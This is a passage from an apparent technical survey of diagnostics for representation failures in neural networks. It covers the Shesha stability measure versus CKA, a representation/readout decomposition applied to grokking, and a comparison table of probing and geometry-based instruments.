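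*The Geometric Canary* (2026) uses a version of Shesha to monitor change and compares it with CKA on 23 pairs of language models before and after instruction training. Shesha registered 1.96 times as much change on average, but the two measures have different scales, so the larger number does not show that Shesha is more accurate. The spiking classifier also shows that a sensitive monitor can respond to harmless changes.

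### Separating the representation from the readout

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) combine several existing measures to find which part of a network is at fault. They write the network as f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ is everything up to the last hidden layer and W is the final linear readout. During training, they track four things: GLUE's critical number of neurons, its other geometric measures, the accuracy of a new linear probe, and *kernel alignment*. Kernel alignment measures how closely the similarities between representations match the pattern of which inputs share a label.

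They describe four warning signs:

- *Readout overfitting.* The gap between training and test accuracy is much larger for the network than for the probe.
- *Degrading representation.* Probe accuracy falls while the critical number of neurons rises.
- *Poor readout.* The probe is much more accurate than the network.
- *Spurious alignment.* The representations match a misleading signal, such as wrong labels, better than the true one.

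The researchers applied this to *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on test data only much later. They used three algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition, with up to two architectures each and three random seeds. Representations began to improve before test accuracy rose, and 5% to 50% of the total fall in the critical number of neurons on test data had happened by then.

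A published example of grokking on MNIST enlarged the initial weights more than fourfold and trained on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Early in training, the readout overfitted and the representation got worse, but both signs disappeared under a standard training recipe. In another network, trained with some deliberately wrong labels, test accuracy fell and then recovered. That network showed every sign except readout overfitting.

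This method distinguishes lost information from unread information, so it is the most useful of the three proposals for the failures described here. But it has been tried mainly on small networks and on training problems that researchers deliberately induced. It examines only the final layer, and it measures separation by the training labels, so it would not detect the failure in encoder A.

### Choosing an instrument

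The table compares these diagnostics with others used in the earlier cases. "Activations" means access to the network's internal values.

| Instrument | Access needed | Labels needed | What it detects | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with a control task | Activations | The property of interest | Information that a linear rule can read | Misses other encodings and does not show use |
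| Three-probe design | Activations in both settings | The property, in both settings | Misaligned information after a shift | Cannot separate lost from nonlinear information |
| Identifiability scores | Activations | All the true factors | Recovery of known factors | MCC can be high for noise and for dropped factors |
| Erasure count | Activations | The property of interest | Rounds of erasure needed to hide a property | Changes with coordinates and procedure |
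| RankMe | Activations | None | Loss of many directions | Can rise while one factor is lost |
| GLUE measures | Activations | Classes | Separability and compression of classes | Unreliable for transformers in the ImageNet comparison |
| Model metamers | Activations and gradients | Human judgements | Changes that the network ignores and people notice | A network that copies its input passes |
| Compression and distinction tests | Output probabilities | The true state and rules | Merged or needlessly split states | Depend on a threshold and do not locate the fault |
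| Trajectory Deviation Index | Activations | Classes | Loose or overlapping classes | Rewards loss of detail within classes |
| Geometric stability (Shesha) | Activations | None | Dependence on which units are used | Changes under a lossless rotation |
| Representation-readout decomposition | Activations, final weights and training checkpoints | Classes | Whether the encoder or the readout is at fault | Covers only the last layer and the training labels |
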